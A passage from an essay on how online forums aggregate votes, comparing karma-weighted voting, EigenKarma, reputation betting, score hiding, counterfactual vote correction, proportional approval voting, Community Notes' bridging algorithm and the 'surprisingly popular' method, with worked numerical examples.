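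Rough weights can do nearly as well as ideal ones. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, consider five voters who are right 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The group is right 82 per cent of the time with equal votes and 90 per cent with ideal weights, which let the best voter decide alone. Abramowitz and Mattei then suppose that a judge who is right only 60 per cent of the time estimates each voter's competence from how often they agree with him. He gives the best voter a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20, but he underrates the others in roughly the same proportion, so the group is still right 89.8 per cent of the time. But they also cite work by Baharad and colleagues in which even ideal weights did little better than equal ones when voters' competence followed a bell curve.

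The difficulty is finding out who is competent. Abramowitz and Mattei mention one method, checking how often each voter sides with the majority. On the question about the wing, this method would give extra weight to the people who share the popular mistake.

### Votes weighted by karma

LessWrong and the EA Forum base a vote's weight on the voter's karma. Members can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. The weights below come from jimrandomh's LessWrong guide to vote strength, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same scale.

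| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The log-odds rule gives the accuracy a voter would need to justify these weights. If newcomers are right 60 per cent of the time, a normal vote worth 2 requires a voter who is right 69 per cent of the time, which is plausible. A strong vote worth 9 requires 97.5 per cent, or 86 per cent if newcomers are right only 55 per cent of the time. Members may also save strong votes for posts they are unusually sure about, which would justify some of the extra weight.

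But karma measures how much people liked what a member wrote, not how well she judges other people's posts. Members who write popular posts may also tend to be better judges, but a mediocre judge can reach 10,000 karma by writing popular posts for ten years.

Members have argued for years about weighted voting, which gives people with more karma stronger votes. In the essay *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, LessWrong member Czynski objects that it turns status into visibility. He or she argues that a high score comes to mean that established members approve, everyone knows that everyone else sees this too, and the big names always seem to be right. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, asked EA Forum members whether votes should be weighted this way. He feared a loop in which posts that fit the dominant view earn more karma, giving people who hold that view more voting power.

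The scale weakens this loop, since a tenfold increase in karma, from 1,000 to 10,000, raises a strong vote only from 6 to 9. Single comments are more vulnerable, because three members with strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 can push a comment down to −6 even if nine others have given it normal upvotes worth 2 each. Members who use strong votes freely also gain more influence than those who hold back. Because karma brings voting power, downvoting an opponent's old posts weakens his future votes.

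Defenders of weighted voting reply that equal votes are worse. One said he didn't want most people on the internet to have an equal vote, and wanted "the people who've proven themselves to have more say." A LessWrong developer pointed to Reddit, where a post that reaches the front page gets votes from outsiders who may care little about the subreddit's subject. Weighted voting also makes fake accounts less useful, because a new account has the weakest vote.

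Czynski thought the site had been getting worse, but one reply pointed out that weighted voting might have been keeping even worse posts off the page. The member who believed he had first proposed weighted votes there came to agree that status was a serious drawback, though perhaps not one that outweighed the benefits. The forums could test this by recounting old votes with equal weights and checking which totals agree better with the yearly reviews. If equal weights did as well, the forums could adopt the mildest change on Czynski's list, which is to sort by unweighted votes and still display the weighted ones.

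### Weights from trust and from good judgement

EigenKarma weights a member's votes by who has upvoted that member as well as by how many people have. It borrows from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that other important pages link to. Similarly, an upvote counts for more if trusted members have upvoted the person casting it. Trust is therefore defined circularly, but a computer can calculate it by solving a set of equations.

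Suppose Ada gives all her upvotes to Ben, Ben divides his equally between Ada and Cara, and Cara gives all hers to Ada. If each person's weight passes to the people they upvote, then

Ada = ½ Ben + Cara, Ben = Ada, Cara = ½ Ben

If the three weights add up to 1, Ada and Ben each have 0.4 and Cara has 0.2. If each of the three had cast ten upvotes, ordinary karma would put Ada ahead of Ben by 15 to 10. EigenKarma makes them equal because all of Ben's upvotes come from Ada, whom the others trust. A voting ring gains little, since its members' upvotes carry weight only if somebody outside the ring trusts them.

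Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuilding of LessWrong in 2017, experimented with a system of this kind. *Improving on the Karma System*, a 2021 proposal by the member Max Harms, quotes him on two drawbacks. New members would have no influence unless the site gave them some, and a post's points would keep changing as trust shifted, so authors couldn't tell what readers had rewarded. In a later prototype built by volunteers, each reader has a personal network of trust, so upvotes from strangers don't affect what she sees. One critic worried that a newcomer's posts would reach nobody. Privacy is another problem, because someone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusts.

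Harms preferred to measure judgement directly. Readers would rate posts from half a star to five stars. The site would choose a small random sample for moderators to review, favouring posts on which ratings differ. Members whose ratings were close to the moderator's would gain reputation, and their future ratings would count for more.

The site would treat each rating as a bet. Suppose a member with 3 points of reputation gives a new post its first rating, 4 stars. Every post starts with two imaginary ratings that average 2.75, and hers raises the average to 3.5. She wins the bet if a moderator gives the post more than 3 stars, and the site estimates her chance of winning at 71.5 per cent. A standard formula for sizing bets then stakes 1.29 of her 3 points. People who skim and rate carelessly would gradually lose their influence. Under an ordinary vote score, they have the most influence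 because they vote on the most posts.

To estimate competence, this scheme relies on the moderators' judgment instead of the majority's. If the moderators believed the wrong account of the wing, engineers would lose reputation for rating the correct one highly. Commenters raised the more practical objections that Amazon has taught people to give five stars by default, that few new members would understand the mathematics, and that people will try harder to manipulate a number they care more about. One pointed out that a reader who thinks a 2-star post deserves 3.5 would give it 5 to pull the average up. Harms agreed and replaced the average with a median, so that ratings of 3.5 and 5 have the same effect while the median is below 3.5.

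### A separate vote for agreement

With a single vote, a reader who finds a comment well argued but rejects its conclusion has to choose which judgment to express. LessWrong lets readers vote twice, once on the comment's overall value and once on whether they agree with it. Its developers wanted to move votes away from agreement "and towards being based on argument quality," as one of them wrote in reply to Harms. The site sorts comments by overall value, so a comment with +30 for value and −12 for agreement stays near the top, and readers can see that most voters think it is worth reading but mistaken. The EA Forum later adopted the same two votes for comments.

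The developers also tried more voting categories. In *Open Thread Jan 2022 Vote Experiment* (2022), members could vote on qualities such as a comment's truth and aim. One participant said he would write worse comments if he had to think about how each would score on truth, aim and clarity, and asked for a way to hide everything except karma.

Members disagreed about using two votes. One preferred a single vote that combined how glad he was that someone had written a comment with how much he agreed with it, because he would rather recommend true comments than false ones. Another wanted members to use the second vote to mark a comment "true" or "false", since people may agree out of loyalty. Several found it tiring to judge every comment twice, and one offered to bet that the two scores would move together in most cases.

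If he was right, the second vote changes the order of only a few comments, though these may matter most because they are well-argued dissent. It doesn't correct for honest mistakes, since readers who share the mistake will vote for the comment both times.

### Changing the order in which people see items

A site could remove the position effect by showing items in random order, which would give them all equal exposure, but this would take many views. In an earlier example, each post needed 1,000 views before the votes could show, nine times in ten, which of two posts was better liked when 3 per cent of viewers upvote one and 2 per cent upvote the other. At that rate, a site with 1,000 new posts a day would need a million views a day, mostly of posts that few people want to read.

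In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) showed science stories to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. One group saw the stories in random order. The researchers used the share of this group who voted for each story as a measure of its appeal, which is close to the preference people would show if every story got equal exposure. A second group saw the most popular story first. A third saw the story with the most recent vote first, so each new vote moved a story to the top.

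In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, a story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down. When stories were ordered by popularity, the order hardly changed after the first 50 or so voters. They ran this condition twice, and among the most appealing quarter of the stories, the votes in one run showed no reliable relation to the votes in the other. When stories were ordered by latest vote, votes were roughly proportional to appeal, and votes in the two runs matched much more closely.

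However, the popularity order gave readers a better page. For most readers, at least 40 per cent of the first 20 stories came from the most appealing fifth. Most saw fewer of these stories with the latest-vote order, and a random order would give about 20 per cent. So the orders that measured taste best also showed people more stories they didn't care for.

A site can reduce this conflict by ranking items by estimated appeal instead of by votes. In a model of a music market, *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* found that ranking songs by estimated quality led to more downloads than ranking them by past downloads or at random, even when the songs that looked most attractive before people tried them were the worst. But people have to try each song before the site can estimate its quality, so a news site would still need to show new posts to some users.

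### Hiding the score

Hiding scores until people have voted would prevent herding. In April 2026 the LessWrong member TurnTrout complained in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that readers see a comment's author, karma and agreement score before its text. He proposed hiding both scores for the first hour and then showing them below the text.

The evidence from LessWrong is thin. TurnTrout cites a 2013 experiment by the writer gwern, who randomly upvoted or downvoted posts by eight members and left a comment with a stock explanation. A month later, the scores of the two groups differed by about 10 points, which was too small a difference to rule out chance with so few posts.

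Habryka objected that hiding scores would take away their main use. He reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past, and whether a comment has 2 points or 35 makes a big difference to whether he wants to read it. He also said that he often looks for comments that an early downvote has pushed below zero by bad luck and upvotes them so that others will see them, which he couldn't do without seeing the total. By the end of the exchange he was inclined to accept hidden scores for comments, though not for posts. He also suggested that the site collapse a comment only after at least two people have downvoted it, which would deal with some of the bad luck without hiding scores.

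One commenter suggested making members choose between seeing the scores and voting, or giving less weight to votes from people who had already seen the scores. Readers could still use the scores, and the site would collect some independent votes. But few people vote, and fewer might if they had to read without scores to guide them. Independent votes may also not help much, since hidden votes did no better than visible ones in the experiment where students learned from explanations chosen by voters.

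### Correcting the votes afterwards

A site can also leave its page alone and correct for position and herding by calculation. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had been at the top of the page with equal numbers of positive and negative votes. The method uses the order in which votes arrived. It treats the chance that a vote is positive as depending on

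q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D)

where q is the answer's quality, R the share of positive votes so far, L the answer's relative length and D its place on the page. A standard curve turns this sum into a probability. The software finds the values of q, λ, ν and β that best fit the whole voting history, then calculates what each answer's votes would have been under the same conditions.

If answers A and B each get three upvotes, A while ranked first and B while ranked second, the method rates B slightly higher (0.486 against 0.466) because votes are harder to get at lower ranks. If one answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, and another gets the same votes alternately, both have a score of 0, but the method rates the first one lower because its downvotes went against the visible majority.

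The researchers applied this to the 120 largest communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They had no direct measure of quality, so they used the positivity of the comments under an answer and a helpfulness rating by the AI model GPT-4o as substitutes. The adjusted order matched these better than raw vote totals did in 79 to 84 per cent of communities, depending on the measure.

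The improvement was consistent, but the match remained poor. On the politics site, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with comment sentiment rose from 0.03 to 0.17. If no answers tie, this means that the adjusted order puts about 59 per cent of pairs in the same order as the comments do, compared with 51 per cent for raw totals. With GPT-4o's ratings, the share of pairs in the same order rose from 54 to 63 per cent. On the philosophy site, the adjustment made hardly any difference.

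A low correlation could mean that the adjusted order is poor or that the substitute measures of quality are poor. Commenters may be as biased as voters, and people often comment to correct a good answer. The two measures are also not independent, because GPT-4o read the comments as well as the answer. The adjustment did better than raw totals in a test with known quality, but the researchers generated the votes from their own model, which favours a method that assumes that model.

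The method has no record of people who read an answer without voting. It also assumes that, apart from quality, only length affects both an answer's place and its votes, though a well-known author's name could affect both too. It can't help with posts that nobody has voted on, which include most of those that fail in their first hour.

### Sharing out the page

Even after votes are corrected for exposure, the largest group's favorites still fill every place on the page. Proportional approval voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, divides the places among groups. A reader's first approved item on the page counts as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and the rule chooses the page with the highest total across all readers. Each further item that a group likes therefore adds less to the total.

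If the 600 readers who like X posts approve of every X post and nothing else, and the 400 who like Y posts approve of every Y post and nothing else, the first X post adds 600 to the total, the second 300 and the third 200. The first Y post adds 400, the second 200 and the third 133. Choosing the ten largest additions gives six X posts and four Y posts, in proportion to the readers. Aziz and colleagues proved that this rule always meets extended justified representation, the condition that entitles the 400 readers to four places.

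Real votes are much sparser, which weakens the rule. In the earlier example, readers upvoted only 20 per cent of the posts they liked. After the page has one X post, only the 120 X readers who upvoted it count for less, and the other 480 still count in full. A site that fills the page one post at a time this way ends up with seven or eight X posts and two or three Y posts. That is better than no Y posts, but the 400 Y readers still get less than their share. A site could do better by using past votes to infer which posts each reader would approve of, as Revel and colleagues did for comments about campus protests.

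The rule also requires a record of who cast which vote, since totals don't show whether the same people upvoted two posts. Sites have these records, but outsiders can't check the result without them. As with ordinary voting, a group can try to look bigger than it is by opening new accounts.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another way to counter majority taste is to reward posts that appeal to both sides. The largest example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write notes to correct or add to posts, and others rate the notes as helpful or not. At first the majority decided which notes to show. In March 2022 the company switched to "bridging", which gives more weight to agreement between people with different views.

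*Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula, which predicts the rating that a user u will give a note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a common baseline and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The software places raters on a line according to their past ratings, and f_u is the rater's position on it. f_n is the note's slant, meaning which end of the line it appeals to. The remaining term, i_n, is the support that neither generosity nor slant explains, and X shows notes whose i_n is at least 0.40.

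Suppose 80 raters are at +1 on the line and 20 at −1, and the baseline and generosity add up to 0.15. All 80 rate note P helpful and the other 20 don't, so P has 80 per cent support. Note Q has 60 per cent support on each side. Majority rule ranks P higher. Bridging averages the two sides' support with equal weight, which gives 0.50 for P and 0.60 for Q. Subtracting 0.15 leaves 0.35 and 0.45, so X shows only Q. The real software also penalises large values, which pulls a note's support towards zero until enough people have rated it.

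Meta has adopted bridging as well. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares contributors' ratings before and after X's switch and reports less polarisation. Research by Allen and colleagues, cited in *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in several languages, suggests that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects.

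X's caution means that it shows few notes, and shows them late. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 notes and found that 34 per cent had too few ratings to pass the threshold but would pass if they received more of the same kind. It proposes publishing notes earlier when the platform's past decisions support doing so. The caution stops a few accounts from getting a note published. A published note can also lose that status, because the software keeps recalculating it as ratings come in (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

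X also places raters on a single scale, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns. Raters who differ over party politics may share a view on a foreign war, and the model would then count their agreement about the war as agreement between opponents. More basically, agreement across camps doesn't guarantee accuracy. A true note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it, and both sides may believe the same falsehood.

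### When most voters share a mistake

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), by Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, proposes the "surprisingly popular" method, which is intended to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than voters predicted.

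Suppose 60 per cent of readers believe the familiar account of the wing and 40 per cent know that it is wrong. The believers can't see why anyone would disagree, and predict on average that 85 per cent of readers will accept it. The others know how common the mistake is, and predict 70 per cent. The average prediction is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70 = 79 per cent, but only 60 per cent accept the familiar account. The method picks the correct answer because it gets 40 per cent, more than the 21 per cent people predicted.

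People who know the truth often know about the mistake too, while the reverse is rarer. The method uses this difference, which votes leave out. Prelec and colleagues tested it on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which favours answers that get more votes than voters predicted, can go wrong when a mistaken minority knows that it is a minority. Suppose 30 per cent of readers believe in a useless remedy for back pain and predict that 20 per cent will agree with them. The other 70 per cent have hardly heard of it and predict 5 per cent. The average prediction is 9.5 per cent, well below the actual 30 per cent, so the method favours the remedy. The method also needs a second response from every voter and a question with a definite answer, so it could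 suit a programming site but not one for photographs.

The best voting rule depends on how voters' mistakes are related, which a site seldom knows. Shapley and Grofman give an example with three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other, the majority is right 64 per cent of the time. Following the majority when the vote is two to one, but doing the opposite when it is unanimous, gives the right answer 68 per cent of the time, because a unanimous vote is always wrong.

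### Fixes that work against each other

The surprisingly popular method fails if the site displays scores. Readers who can see that 60 per cent have chosen an answer will predict 60 per cent, and no answer can then be more popular than predicted. Harms's scheme, by contrast, requires the site to display ratings, because members earn reputation by noticing that a rating is too low or too high. If the site hid ratings to prevent herding, members would have much less reason to correct them.

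Correcting for position helps good posts that started badly, but it also helps cheats. In the earlier example, a Hacker News story in fortieth place would collect about 1.1 upvotes in half an hour. If five friends also upvote it, it has more than five times the expected number, and a formula that divides votes by expected votes would rank it among the best stories on the site. In raw votes, it would still be far behind the first-place story, which collects about 27. The usual protection is to wait for more votes, as Community Notes does, but this again puts posts that start low at a disadvantage.

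Bridging and proportional voting address the same complaint in opposite ways. Bridging fills a page with posts that neither side rejects, while proportional voting fills it with the posts each side likes best. In the example with X and Y posts, each kind gets upvotes from 20 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of the other, which averages 11 per cent if both groups count equally. A post that 12 per cent of each group upvote would rank above them all under bridging. Bridging suits a correction that everyone will see, but it would be a poor way to choose posts for a forum of specialists, because a post on tax law that only tax lawyers upvote has no support from the other side.

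Weighted votes conflict with proportional shares too. If the 400 Y readers had double votes, the proportional rule would treat them as 800 people and give them about six of the ten places. That is right if the extra weight reflects better judgement about which posts are accurate, but not if the two groups just like different things. A site may have some posts where accuracy matters and others that are a matter of taste, and a single weight for each member can't be right for both.
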